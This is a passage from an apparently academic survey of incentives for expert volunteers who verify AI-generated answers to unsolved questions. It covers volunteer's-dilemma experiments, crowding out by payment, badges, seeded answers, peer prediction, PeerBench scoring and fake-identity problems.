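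Requiring two reviews for each verdict, as the hypothetical platform in the previous section did, can also deter volunteers, because the first review is wasted unless someone adds a second. If every expert expects no one else to review an answer, nobody starts. Platforms can reduce this problem by recruiting reviewers in pairs or by showing which answers need only one more review.

### What happens when people play the game

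Experiments give mixed support to the prediction about large groups. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found that laboratory players volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But larger groups were also less likely to have no volunteer, which is the opposite of the prediction. Goeree and colleagues could explain this by assuming some randomness in people's decisions. In *Yes, I'll do it*, an experiment with groups of three to about a hundred people who played only once, willingness to volunteer didn't consistently rise or fall with group size.

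The experiment closest to reviewing, reported in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, used real work. Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025) hired people in an online labour market to rate 30 forum comments for hate speech, which took about 15 minutes and paid 0.90 euros. They then asked for a volunteer to rate 30 more. If at least one member of a team agreed, everyone in it received another 0.90 euros. Between 51 and 55 percent volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members, so in the teams of 300 about 160 people offered to do a job that needed one. The workers did respond to incentives, as 68 percent agreed when only their own work could earn them the bonus and 27 percent when there was no bonus.

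Hillenbrand and colleagues suspected that people ignored team size because the ratings were useful for research on hate speech. In a follow-up with 338 people, they told some participants that nobody would use the extra ratings. In that group, 72 percent volunteered in teams of three and 55 percent in teams of thirty. Among those told that the ratings mattered, the rates were 73 and 64 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanation is plausible, but the drops of 17 and 9 points are too similar to confirm it in a sample of this size.

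Workers were also more likely to volunteer if they expected a teammate to do so, although the theory predicts the opposite. Perhaps they didn't want to be the lazy one. If experts behave the same way, a platform should show that others are reviewing rather than stress how badly it needs help. But the researchers didn't vary these expectations, and people who are willing to volunteer may assume that others are too.

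Rating comments for fifteen minutes is also very different from checking a proof for four hours. Workers who found the task more tiring, duller or less important volunteered less. The dilemma also arises only if b is larger than c, and most experts would probably not spend an afternoon to learn whether a stranger's question now has a correct answer. For them, the pure model predicts no review, however the platform asks, so those who do volunteer must get something else from the work.

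### Warm glow

Economists had a similar problem with charity. A donor who cares only that a cause has enough money should give less when others give more, and hardly anything to a cause with millions of donors. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, added the act of giving to the donor's utility:

U = U(x, g, y)

Here x is what the donor consumes, g is their own gift and y is the total amount of the public good. A pure altruist cares only about x and y. If U also rises with g, the donor gets a "warm glow" from giving and will keep giving even when others could cover the need. For a reviewer, g would be the reviews they do themselves and y would be all the reliable verdicts on the platform.

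Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, tried to count such people. They put subjects in groups of two to eight and gave $10 to everyone except one member. Any of the others could give up a small sum so that this member received the rest of the $10. Each group needed only one donor, and the first to volunteer paid. Someone who volunteers immediately, when waiting might let another person pay, evidently wants to be the one who helps. Bergstrom and colleagues call people whose warm glow is at least as large as the cost "let-me-do-it" types. "Last-resort" types prefer that somebody else pays but will step in if nobody does. The remaining people would rather leave the member without help than pay.

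When helping was anonymous, 22 percent of participants were let-me-do-it types at a cost of $1, and 15 percent were at $4. Announcing the donor's name to the room raised the share to 36 percent at $1, but only to 19 percent at $4. This suggests that badges may do little to encourage people to check hard answers, which takes a lot of effort.

With warm glow, large pools help again. If 15 percent of experts would happily do a review themselves, a pool of ten has an 80 percent chance of containing at least one of them, but a pool of three has only a 39 percent chance. In a subfield with three qualified people, a platform therefore depends on last-resort types, who need to know that nobody else will do the review. In the anonymous $4 version, about 60 percent of subjects refused when there were three or more possible helpers, and 40 percent when they were the only one. This supports asking experts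 personally, at least among people deciding about a few dollars in a laboratory.

If every completed review gives a volunteer the same warm glow, the volunteer has no reason to choose the long ones, and the answers that most need an expert will wait longest.

### Career signalling

In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, Lerner and Tirole (2002) asked why skilled programmers write software and give it away. Part of their answer is that good public code can later lead to a job offer, to investors or to the respect of other programmers. They argue that this incentive is stronger when the relevant audience can see the work, when effort makes a clear difference to the result, and when the result reveals talent.

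Unlike open-source code, reviews of AI answers do poorly on all these counts. The people who hire mathematicians don't read UQ. Finding that a cited article doesn't exist is useful, but anyone with a library login could do it. Confirming a difficult proof does take talent, but a reader who sees only the verdict "correct" can't tell a week of careful work from a lucky guess. A hiring committee would learn more from a signed report that explains how the crucial step works, but such a report takes longer to write.

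Lerner and Tirole also note that programmers who want an audience prefer projects that already attract other programmers, so a new platform starts at a disadvantage that good design won't remove. The motive is weakest for established specialists, who have little left to prove and are often the only people able to judge a narrow question. *Surveys and contribution records: what experts say and what they do* covers whether contributors do slow down once they have found a job.

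### How a payment can spoil a good reputation

If volunteers are scarce, paying them looks like the obvious remedy. Bénabou and Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), built a model in which payment can reduce the amount of work people do, without assuming that money changes how much they care. It works through what observers conclude. A person chooses how much to contribute, a, to make the following as large as possible:

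(v_a + v_y·y)·a − C(a) + μ_a·E(v_a | a, y) − μ_y·E(v_y | a, y)

For a reviewer, the terms mean this:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | the number of reviews |
| v_a | how much the reviewer values the good that a review does |
| y | the payment per review |
| v_y | how much money matters to the reviewer |
| C(a) | the cost in time and effort |
| E(v_a given a, y) | how public-spirited observers think the reviewer is, given the reviews and the payment |
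| E(v_y given a, y) | how greedy observers think the reviewer is |
| μ_a, μ_y | how much these two opinions matter to the reviewer, multiplied by how visible the work is |

Observers see only that somebody did a review and what the platform paid for it, not the reviewer's v_a or v_y. An unpaid review is good evidence that the reviewer cares, but a reviewer who is paid may just want the money.

A made-up example shows how a fee can reduce the number of reviewers. Among a hundred experts, thirty care about their field. Each of the thirty counts the effort of a review as a loss of 100 points, the good it does as a gain of 25, and a reputation as someone who certainly cares as a gain of 80. They come out 5 points ahead (25 + 80 − 100), so all thirty review. Now the platform offers a fee. The thirty already earn plenty and are indifferent to it, but ten others, who don't care about the field,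 value the fee at 150 points and sign up. Only 75 percent of the forty reviewers now care, so the reputation is worth 60 points. The thirty would lose 15 points by reviewing, so they stop, and the platform is left with ten paid reviewers.

Economists call this crowding out. It happens only if people differ in how much they want money and observers don't know who wants it. If everyone valued the fee equally, observers could not infer anything about a reviewer's greed from it. A fee also can't spoil a reviewer's public reputation if nobody learns who did the review. But Bénabou and Tirole point out that people also judge themselves, and a paid reviewer may wonder afterwards why they did it. In *Doing Good or Doing Well?* (2009), Ariely, Bracha and Meier found in experiments that money is more likely to backfire when the good deed is public.

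The size of the fee also matters. In the model, contributions can drop sharply as soon as the reward rises above zero, and can keep falling over a wide range of payments. A large enough fee attracts people who work for the money, and total contributions recover. A $20 voucher for an afternoon's work is therefore riskier than paying either nothing or a professional rate. But Bénabou and Tirole stress that ordinary incentives often work, and the sizes of μ_a and μ_y among expert reviewers are unknown. *Trials of payment, deadlines and obligation for reviewers* covers what happened when journals paid.

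Publicity can create a similar problem. Making reviews more visible raises μ_a and normally brings in more work. But if some people crave attention much more than others, observers start to suspect that a reviewer with a large public profile reviews for the attention. Praise then loses part of its value, as a paid review does.

The model also helps to explain why duty is hard to create from scratch. When nearly everyone contributes, people who refuse look bad, and each additional contributor increases the pressure on the rest. Refereeing for journals is arguably like this in some disciplines. Refusing carries no stigma when hardly anyone contributes, because others can infer almost nothing about a person from it. A new verification platform can therefore offer its early reviewers distinction, but it can't yet make other experts feel ashamed of not reviewing.

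### Badges: fixed thresholds and rankings

Easley and Ghosh (2016), in *Incentives, Gamification, and Game Theory*, analysed badges in a model where people value winning them, prefer less effort and can choose not to take part. They compared badges for reaching a fixed level of contribution, which Stack Overflow uses, with badges for being among the top contributors.

A fixed threshold gives people a reason to reach it but not to go further. If it is too high, the model has an equilibrium in which nobody participates. This is a danger when the work is slow. At four hours per review, a badge for ten reviews takes 40 hours, but the average reviewer on the previous section's hypothetical platform leaves after ten hours. A badge for the first review would suit these reviewers better, with later badges at widening intervals so that another is usually within reach.

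The incentive from a ranking never runs out in this way, because anyone who holds a place can still lose it. Easley and Ghosh show that a fixed number of top places always attracts some participation, because if nobody else contributes, a single review wins a place. This guarantee disappears if the site instead rewards a fixed percentage of those who contribute. Rankings work less well when people start from different positions. If tenth place on an all-time list belongs to someone with 40 reviews, a newcomer needs 41, or 164 hours of work, to take it, and most will not try. Rankings that restart every month or cover one field at a time keep that number lower.

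These are predictions about quantity. Easley and Ghosh allow a badge's value to depend on how many others hold it, but they assume that people want the badge, which is doubtful on a new site.

### A trade between AI companies and forums

The models so far concern a single volunteer, but *From Competition to Collaboration* (Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat, 2026) models a bargain between institutions. AI systems draw visitors away from question-and-answer forums, yet AI developers need the answers people write there. In the proposed exchange, an AI company sends a forum questions that its model can't answer well. The forum gets interesting questions and traffic, and the company gets expert answers to learn from.

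Fono and colleagues' model involves no payments, for reasons close to those of Bénabou and Tirole. They argue that if a forum took payment, its members might feel that somebody else was selling their unpaid work, and leave. The forum might also begin to serve its sponsor. The model assumes both effects, and the simulations don't test them.

The exchange runs in weekly rounds. The company has a private pool of questions and sends the forum at most 100, because the full list would reveal its model's weaknesses. The forum publishes at most 50 of them, using a rule it does not disclose. Each side then adds up the value of the published questions. The forum measures value by page views, and the company measures it by perplexity, which is how poorly a model predicts a text, computed here on the opening words of each question.

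Fono and colleagues simulated a year of this with about 396,000 real questions from five Stack Exchange sites and three small open language models. The company valued questions with high perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model, while the forum valued questions with many views. Perplexity and views had a slightly negative correlation, −0.06 on average. The researchers compared each side's result with an ideal in which both sides share all their information and choose questions together. When the company sent the questions with the highest perplexity, it achieved 38 to 50 percent of its ideal value, and the forum achieved 25 to 31 percent. Both did better when the company also learned to predict which questions the forum would accept, with the company achieving 51 to 63 percent and the forum 59 to 70 percent.

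The same might hold for candidate answers. A developer may get more verdicts in total by sending reviewers answers they would enjoy checking, not just those it most wants checked. The simulation can't confirm this, because it doesn't model experts deciding whether to spend time on a question. It uses page views to measure the community's interest, but UQ's questions were viewed often and never answered, so views can be a poor guide to whether experts will answer. The simulated questions also came from ordinary users, and forum members might react differently to a question or answer they knew a company had sent.

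Perplexity is a rough measure too. Some of the highest-scoring questions had garbled titles, such as "Elasticsearch Match Specified", which suggests that clumsy wording raises the score, as real difficulty does. Fono and colleagues assume that such cases are rare.

### When the beneficiary is a company

If an expert believes a verdict will mainly help a developer improve or advertise its model, the verdict is worth less to the expert, which lowers b in the volunteer's dilemma. The expert may also reason that a company with so much at stake will pay for the check if nobody volunteers, so the chance that it goes undone looks small. Then only people who need very little time or effort to review still do it. Publishing every verdict for anyone to use restores part of b, because the field benefits no matter who else profits.

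Career signalling could work in the other direction, because an AI company is a possible employer and a young researcher may review more eagerly if its staff will read the reviews. This would attract reviewers who want to work in AI but may not be the specialists the questions require.

In Bénabou and Tirole's terms, a review that mostly benefits a firm has a lower v_a and is weaker evidence of public spirit, so fewer people will do it for free. But a fee also does less damage to the reviewer's reputation, so crowding out should be milder, and a company that openly hires experts at a professional rate runs little risk of it. The risk is greater on a non-profit platform whose volunteers see their work as a service to their discipline. If a developer begins to sponsor small payments there, the fee casts doubt on the volunteers' motives, and the sponsor's name on the purpose of the work. Paying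 the platform instead of its reviewers could cause the resentment that Fono and colleagues fear, without compensating anyone who did a review.

Several developers may also compete for the same experts. Bénabou and Tirole show that sponsors who compete for contributors can leave society worse off, because each ignores how its rewards change the reputation of people who contribute elsewhere or not at all. In a subfield with three qualified reviewers, a platform that offers more credit may take a reviewer from another platform without increasing the total number of verdicts.

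## Models of careful checking: rewarding reviewers when nobody knows the answer

A reward can bring in more reviews without more checking. Suppose a platform gives w points for each review, and checking an answer properly takes time and effort that the reviewer values at c points. A careful reviewer gains w − c, while someone who posts a verdict without reading the answer gains w. The difference is c however large w is, so a higher reward attracts more reviewers but gives them no more reason to check. The platform has to reward something that only checking can produce, which is hard to identify when nobody knows the right answer.

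### The verifier's dilemma

One option is to pay for errors. If a share q of the answers is wrong and the platform pays a bonus b for each error found, a reviewer who checks an answer gains qb − c on average. Checking is worthwhile only if

qb > c, or q > c/b

With a bonus of 100 and a checking cost of 20, the reviewer gains 30 per answer by checking when half of the answers are wrong. When one in five is wrong, the gain is zero. When one in ten is wrong, the reviewer loses 10 per answer by checking and does better to approve everything unread. This temptation to skip a costly check when a guess would probably be right is called the verifier's dilemma.

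Much of the theory comes from blockchains, where strangers run computations for each other and other strangers check the results. *A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* (2025) contains the same formula, except that the bonus is a deposit forfeited by whoever submitted the wrong result. According to *It Takes Two* (2024), no reward with an upper limit can make checking worthwhile once cheating becomes rare enough. In the example above, the bonus would have to exceed 200 if 10 percent of answers were wrong, and 2,000 if 1 percent were. The simulations in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) show a milder version of this problem, in which checkers could gain by skipping some required steps even when a substantial share of submissions was dishonest.

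A good pre-screening filter can cause the same problem. Suppose half of 1,000 answers are correct, and a filter removes 90 percent of the wrong ones and 5 percent of the correct ones. Experts then receive 475 correct answers and 50 wrong ones, so fewer than one in ten is wrong. Their average return from checking an answer falls from a gain of 30 points to a loss of about 10. A platform that rewards reviewers for finding errors would have to raise the bonus whenever its filter or the AI models improved.

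### When rejecting everything looks accurate

UQ in 2025 had the opposite problem. People checked answers to 91 questions, and for 81 of them (89 percent), none of the answers was correct. At that rate, with a bonus of 100 points, a careful reviewer gains 69 points per answer. But a reviewer who marks every answer wrong without reading it gains 89, because they collect the same bonuses without the effort.

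A penalty for false alarms can correct this. If a reviewer loses f points for rejecting a correct answer, checking beats blind rejection when (1 − q)f > c. With 11 percent of answers correct, f must exceed 182. *How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016) combined large prizes for finding errors with fines for false reports. A computing network can settle a dispute by running the computation again, but a platform for unsolved questions needs another expert to decide whether each alleged error is real.

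Rewarding correct verdicts of either kind doesn't help much. At 100 points per correct verdict, a perfect checker gains 80 after subtracting the effort of checking, while a person who always says "wrong" gains 89. Checking earns more than always giving the more common verdict only when between 20 and 80 percent of answers are wrong. Nie and colleagues' tests of UQ's automatic filters show how misleading accuracy can be. Their percentages imply that 65 of the 500 test answers were correct. The most precise filter gave the right verdict on 85.4 percent of answers, but rejecting all 500 would have been right for 87 percent.

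Asking reviewers for reasons works better for rejections than for confirmations. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* proves its version of the dilemma for checkers who report only "Success" or "Fail". A reviewer who must also point to the false step can't reject answers blindly, because others can check whether that step is false. However, a reviewer who confirms an answer has no single step to point to. The platform can ask that reviewer to explain why the hardest step works, but a chatbot can write a plausible explanation.

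### Seeded answers

Seeded answers are ones the platform already knows to be correct or wrong and mixes in with the others to test reviewers. If half of them are correct and half are wrong, reviewers who approve everything and reviewers who reject everything both fail half of the tests. This holds whatever the share of wrong answers in the rest of the queue, so seeding addresses both problems above.

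Suppose a share s of the queue is seeded, and the platform pays b for each correct verdict on a seeded answer and nothing for the others. Reviewers can't tell which are which. A careful reviewer gains sb − c per answer, and a guesser gains sb/2, so checking is better when

sb/2 > c

If one answer in ten is seeded and a check costs 20, b has to exceed 400. Seeding half the queue lowers this to 80, but then experts spend half their time on answers that need no verdict. Even seeding one in ten would reduce the output of the hypothetical platform in *Models of capacity* from 12.5 settled answers a month to about 11. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, call this approach very wasteful at the scale needed to motivate effort, though they leave out the formal argument. The average reviewer on the hypothetical platform also left after two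 and a half reviews. With one answer in ten seeded, about three quarters of such reviewers would never see a seeded answer, so the platform couldn't use seeds to identify the careless ones.

Announced tests don't work as well. Online courses in which students grade each other often begin with assignments that teachers have already graded. Dasgupta and Ghosh credit a Udacity executive with pointing out that students may do their best on those assignments and then stop trying. Hidden tests can also become recognisable. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023) considers using deliberate mistakes to keep checkers alert on rollups, services that process blockchain transactions in batches and rely on others to challenge errors. Probably only operators close to the project would make such mistakes, so checkers might examine only those operators' batches. Somebody would also have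 to pay for the deposits those operators forfeit.

On a platform for unsolved questions, good seeds are hard to find because nobody knows the answers. To test their filters, Nie and colleagues collected 30 questions that met the same criteria as UQ's but had known answers, such as answers the asker had accepted on Stack Exchange. These questions can test software that works only from the text it is given, but a human reviewer could quickly find the accepted answer by searching. A problem whose author has solved it but not yet published the solution would be harder to recognise as a seed. The platform would need a supply of such problems in every subfield, and each would stop being useful once its solution was published.

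An easier way to test reviewers is to plant an error in a correct proof. But the error has to be as subtle as those that strong AI models make, or reviewers will pass the test by skimming. Test proofs can also be mislabelled, as some of the solutions used to test OSVerify were, and the platform would then penalise its most careful reviewers. Volunteers may also object when they learn that they spent an afternoon checking a proof the platform had already labelled.

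### Peer prediction

Peer prediction scores each reviewer against other reviewers instead of a known answer. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced the method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). Simply paying two reviewers when they agree can encourage lying. Suppose 89 percent of answers are wrong and each reviewer reaches the right verdict 85 percent of the time. Ana checks an answer and concludes that it is correct. Because correct answers are so rare, there is only a 44 percent chance that Ben will also call it correct, so Ana is more likely to be paid if she says "wrong".

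In peer prediction, the platform instead uses Ana's report to predict Ben's. Before she reports, the predicted probability that Ben will say "correct" is 23 percent. It rises to 44 percent if she says "correct" and falls to 16 percent if she says "wrong". The platform then pays Ana according to how well the prediction fits what Ben says, using a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the highest average payment when the stated probability is the true one. Ana's honest report produces the most accurate prediction, so she does best by being honest, provided that Ben is honest too.

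Dasgupta and Ghosh list several weaknesses. The platform has to know how common correct answers are and how accurate the reviewers are. The method also assumes that reviewers have already formed an opinion, as diners have after a meal, but an expert has to work for hours to form one about a proof. And if everyone else always says "wrong", Ana does best by saying "wrong" too. In earlier versions of the method, reviewers could earn more through such blind agreement than through honesty. A related scheme, the Bayesian Truth Serum, also asks reviewers to predict what others will say, but its guarantees hold only with a very large number of reports on each answer.

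### Paying for agreement beyond chance

The rule that Dasgupta and Ghosh propose uses the fact that each reviewer checks several answers. Ana and Ben both review answer 1. Ana also reviews answer 2, which Ben doesn't see, and Ben reviews answer 3, which Ana doesn't see. In its simplest form, the rule is

reward = (1 if they agree on answer 1) − (1 if Ana's verdict on 2 matches Ben's on 3)

Two reviewers who always say "wrong" each earn 1 for agreeing on answer 1 but lose 1 because their verdicts on answers 2 and 3 also match, which leaves each with 0. Reviewers who toss coins also earn 0 on average, because their verdicts match no more often on a shared answer than on different answers.

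Two perfect checkers always agree on answer 1. If 89 percent of answers are wrong, answers 2 and 3 are both wrong with probability 0.89² and both correct with probability 0.11², so the verdicts on them match 80.4 percent of the time. Each reviewer therefore earns 1 − 0.804 = 0.196 on average. More generally, if both reach the right verdict with probability p, and a share q of answers is wrong, then

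average reward = 2q(1 − q)(2p − 1)²

The last line of the paper's own derivation omits the factor of 2. The platform multiplies the reward by a constant large enough to cover the cost of checking. For a cost of 20 points, the formula gives:

| Share of answers that are wrong | Reward, perfect checkers | Reward, checkers right 85% of the time | Multiplier needed if checkers are right 85% of the time |
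|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2,062 |
| 89% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 209 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 82 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.09 | 227 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2,062 |

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that it is an equilibrium for everyone to work hard and report honestly, meaning that no reviewer gains by changing strategy alone, and that no other equilibrium pays reviewers more. If each answer also has even a small chance of going to a trusted reviewer who is honest and right more than half the time, this is essentially the only equilibrium. A platform could employ a few experts as trusted reviewers. But the verifier's dilemma returns at both ends of the table, where the reward almost disappears. *It Takes Two* proposes peer prediction as a solution to the dilemma, but it also reports that a standard version fails as cheating becomes very rare, because that version's scores grow without limit.

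The proof also depends on assumptions that are doubtful for expert reviewers. Ana and Ben must not know who else reviews the same answers, or they could agree to say "correct" whenever an answer's queue number is even and "incorrect" otherwise. They would then always agree on shared answers and match half the time on different ones, which earns each of them 0.5, more than twice what perfect checkers get. In a subfield with three qualified people, reviewers can easily guess who the others are, and if the site shows reviews publicly, they don't have to guess.

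Reviewers can also coordinate by accident, by using the same AI tool. Suppose Ana and Ben both paste each answer into the same chatbot and copy its verdict, and the chatbot approves 30 percent of the answers for reasons unrelated to their correctness. If it always gives them both the same verdict, they earn 0.42 each, again more than perfect checkers. A chatbot's verdicts vary between runs, which would lower this figure. The rule detects blind repetition, which produces the same verdict for every answer, but it can't detect a shared source of error that varies from one answer to the next. A shared rule of thumb, such as "answers from the newest model are correct", would also go undetected.

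Scoring is also difficult when reviews are scarce. Each reviewer must check at least one answer that a colleague also checks and others that the colleague hasn't seen, all drawn from a pool in which every answer is equally likely to be correct. A specialist who reviews only one answer can't receive a score.

### PeerBench: scoring reviewers against the consensus

*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes PeerBench, a prototype that scores reviewers by a simpler kind of agreement. Contributors write secret tests for AI models, and reviewers judge the quality of each test, which determines how much it counts in the ranking of models. The reviewers don't check AI answers, but the platform also has to reward judgments it can't verify.

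The server assigns each test at random to reviewers until it has at least three valid reviews. Each reviewer rates the test with a whole number from −1 to 2, and the test's final quality is the average of these ratings, with more weight for reviewers who have a better reputation. A reviewer's score is the Pearson correlation between their ratings and these averages, which is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. Reviewers with high scores get priority for new tests, and the platform can remove those whose scores stay low. In the full design, participants also pay a deposit, which they can lose if they consistently disagree with the consensus.

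Suppose two generalists and one specialist rate five tests, and all three start with the same weight. Only the specialist notices that test 1 marks correct solutions as wrong.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist A | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.94 |
| Generalist B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.94 |
| Specialist | −1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.74 |
| Consensus | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | |

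The specialist would have scored 1 by overlooking the error and rating test 1 as the others did. Reporting it lowered the specialist's score by 0.26 and each of the two generalists' scores by only 0.06. If the platform used these scores as weights in the next round, the specialist's share of the vote would fall from 33 to 28 percent. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's proposed rule, the specialist would also have lost the reward for agreeing on that test. Rules based on agreement work when most reviewers who try can find the truth, which is least likely for questions that only one available person understands.

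PeerBench also shows each review to the other reviewers of the same test. A reviewer who waits can copy the earlier ratings and score well, so the consensus may contain fewer independent judgments than there are reviews. Hiding reviews until everyone has submitted would prevent this. PeerBench could also let reviewers revise their ratings after reading each other's reasons, and score the first ratings against the revised consensus. The generalists could then confirm what the specialist found, even though they had missed it themselves.

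Wohnig and colleagues present the design as a starting point. They ask for further work on mechanism design and game-theoretic analysis of its security, and say reviewers would need incentives to participate consistently, perhaps money or platform credits. They publish each test once it leaves use, so anyone can report problems the reviewers missed. But the formula for the reviewer score doesn't account for problems found this way, so a specialist who turns out to have been right doesn't automatically recover the lost reputation.

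### When a heavier workload makes superficial review pay

The models so far treat the share of wrong answers as given. In *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) let the people who submit work respond to how reviewers behave. In their evolutionary game, people gradually switch to whatever currently brings greater rewards. Authors choose between exploratory research and research designed mainly to get accepted. Reviewers choose between assessing work carefully and assessing it superficially, relying on signs such as polish and familiar structure.

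In the paper's example, careful reviewers accept 65 percent of exploratory papers and 45 percent of acceptance-oriented ones, and superficial reviewers do the reverse. An accepted paper is worth 1 to its author. Exploratory work costs 0.2 and acceptance-oriented work 0.1. If x is the share of authors who write for acceptance and y the share of reviews that are superficial, then

author's advantage from writing for acceptance = −0.1 + 0.4y

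reviewer's advantage from superficial review = −0.2 + 0.4x

The second formula rises with x because papers written for acceptance add to the workload, and superficial review saves more time when there is more to read. Authors start to prefer writing for acceptance once a quarter of reviews are superficial, and reviewers start to prefer superficial review once half of authors write for acceptance.

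The game has two stable outcomes. Either all research is exploratory and all review is careful, or all researchers write for acceptance and no reviewer reads closely. Both outcomes persist because anyone who changes alone does worse. Which one a community reaches depends on where it starts and how fast researchers and reviewers adjust. When both groups adjusted at the same speed, 532 of the 1,681 starting points that Liu and colleagues tested led to the careful outcome.

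The community accepts the same number of papers in both outcomes, but their scientific value is 40 percent lower in the superficial one. This loss comes from the assumption that an accepted acceptance-oriented paper is worth 0.6 times as much as an accepted exploratory one. If it were worth 1.2 times as much, the superficial outcome would be better for science, even though everyone would behave the same way.

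In the model, an outside body can end the superficial outcome by giving more than 75 percent of submissions a careful review that decides whether they are accepted, or by giving careful reviewers a reward above 0.2. A temporary reward can also work if it lasts until enough people have changed for the new habits to continue without it. When 80 percent of authors and reviewers started with bad habits, a reward of 0.3 had to last 43 units of model time. Liu and colleagues state that their parameters are illustrative and that model time doesn't correspond to calendar time, so these figures don't predict what a real journal or platform would need.

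The mechanism could still apply to AI answers. A developer whose model gains credit from superficial approvals has a reason to submit polished answers in bulk, and a longer queue makes superficial approval more tempting. In the paper's example, doubling the number of papers that acceptance-oriented authors produce makes the careful outcome unstable, even if every reviewer starts out careful. AI models can increase the number of answers far more than that. But this feedback loop also depends on reviewers approving polished answers, and UQ's reviewers rejected most of what they read. Liu and colleagues found that their example settled into careful review if authors' behaviour stopped affecting reviewers' incentives. A platform could therefore break the loop by limiting how many answers each developer may have awaiting review.

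The model also assumes that an institution paying for a review can tell whether it was careful, which is what seeded answers and peer prediction try to make possible. Liu and colleagues suggest, among other untested proposals, rewarding decisive counterexamples and successful confirmations by the same standard of evidence. They would also require independent judgment of that evidence rather than agreement with an AI recommendation, and wouldn't count several AI agents built on one model as independent confirmation.

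### Cash and free identities

Money creates a further problem on a platform where anyone can open an account. Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, study contests in which people or AI agents submit improvements to a shared solution under as many names as they like. They replay the record of one real contest under its published prize schedule to show how easily prizes for rank can go wrong. On one track, the winner of a round could have split the same work between two accounts, taken first and second prize, and earned $9,600 instead of $6,000. They don't claim that anyone did this.

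If progress can be measured exactly, the solution is to pay for each measured gain at a price fixed in advance. A person who splits their work between two accounts then earns the same as with one, and a person who copies the best solution and improves it slightly earns money only for the improvement.

When measurement is noisy, useless submissions sometimes look like improvements. In one of Zanolini and Le's experiments, a single-run check was given a program in which only a variable's name had changed, and accepted it 8 times out of 20. They prove, under their assumptions about noise, that any scheme which pays for real improvements and never takes money back must also pay something for useless ones. They propose charging a fee for each submission, at least as large as the average profit from luck. In a simulation, someone who submitted 100 useless copies earned $6,172 without a fee and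 about nothing with a fee of $62. Honest participants also paid the fee, which came to about 12 percent of their earnings.

The analysis covers people who solve problems and assumes that verifiers are honest and unpaid. Its reasoning still applies to reviewers, who are harder to pay safely because a verdict on an open question produces no measurable gain. Dasgupta and Ghosh, for example, suggest adding 1 to every reward so that no reviewer owes money. With a multiplier of 150 and 89 percent of answers wrong, a perfect checker would then gain about 159 points after effort, while somebody who always says "wrong" would gain 150 for no work. If accounts are free, that person could open a hundred of them. Two accounts with the same owner could also review the same answer and agree on purpose.

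A fee could remove the profit from guessing here too. Suppose one answer in ten is seeded, a correct verdict on a seeded answer pays 600 points, and each review carries a fee of 30. A guesser earns 30 on average and pays 30, so guessing makes no profit on average, however many accounts they use. A careful reviewer earns 60 on average, pays 30 and puts in effort worth 20, which leaves 10. But experts would have to pay to help the platform, and many would probably refuse. The fee also adds to the risk of crowding out described in *Models of motive*. *Trials of payment, deadlines and obligation for reviewers* covers how payment affected the quality of real reviews.

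Symbolic rewards are less vulnerable to fake identities, because a reputation split among ten invented names is worth little. Rankings can still be distorted if one person's accounts support each other's verdicts. A platform that pays cash would do better to confirm who its reviewers are. PeerBench asks participants to register with credentials such as an institutional email address, and in a subfield with three qualified people, their identities are easy to confirm. The platform could pay those three for signed reports and still let anyone else post unpaid reviews.

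## Field experiments on invitations, thanks and awards

The models of motive depend on quantities that nobody has measured for expert reviewers, such as how much a specialist values public credit. Field experiments can show how people respond to credit. Researchers randomly assign people different messages or rewards in their normal surroundings and compare what they do next. The main experiments so far took place on Wikipedia, and the one most similar to reviewing involved academic economists.

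### An invitation to 4,000 economists

In *Motivating Experts to Contribute to Digital Public Goods*, Chen, Farzan and colleagues (2024) asked economists to comment on Wikipedia articles in their fields. This resembles community verification, because unpaid specialists point out what is wrong with a text somebody else wrote, and their comments are published. The team wrote to 3,974 economists between May and December 2016. All had at least five papers on RePEc, a public archive of economics research, so software could identify each person's field and search for related Wikipedia articles.

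Every email asked the economist to "spend 10-20 minutes providing feedback on a few Wikipedia articles" in a named field, and mentioned that the average article gets 426 views a month. The rest of the message varied at random. About half also read that the team would select only articles with over 1,000 views in the past month, so that many readers would benefit. About a third read nothing about citations, and another third read that the articles might cite their research, in one of three wordings, such as "are likely to cite your research". The remaining third read the citation message and a promise that a Wikipedia page for volunteer editors of economics articles would acknowledge their contributions.

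These choices produce six different emails. Among the 3,346 economists who opened theirs, the following shares clicked "Yes" or "No", and the rest did not reply:

| Message about credit | Average readership: yes | Average readership: no | Over 1,000 views: yes | Over 1,000 views: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8% | 31.1% | 44.9% | 28.8% |
| Possible citation | 49.0% | 24.7% | 51.3% | 22.7% |
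| Possible citation and acknowledgement | 47.8% | 26.1% | 49.6% | 22.5% |

The highest acceptance rate, 51 percent, was among economists who read about both the high readership and a possible citation. It was about six points higher than among those who read only about the high readership. On its own, this difference would be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. But Chen and colleagues made many comparisons, which raises the chance that at least one looks significant by luck. After they corrected for this, the probability used to judge significance was 23 percent. The falls in refusals were also not significant at the 5 percent level after correction.

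It's also unclear why a possible citation would attract people. Chen, Farzan and colleagues (2020), in a working paper with the same title, called it a private benefit. The published version instead treats the message as a signal that the article matches the economist's expertise. Both explanations are plausible, since economists might want to see who cites them, or might conclude that they can judge the article quickly. The experiment can't separate the two because no group read about a close match without also reading about citations.

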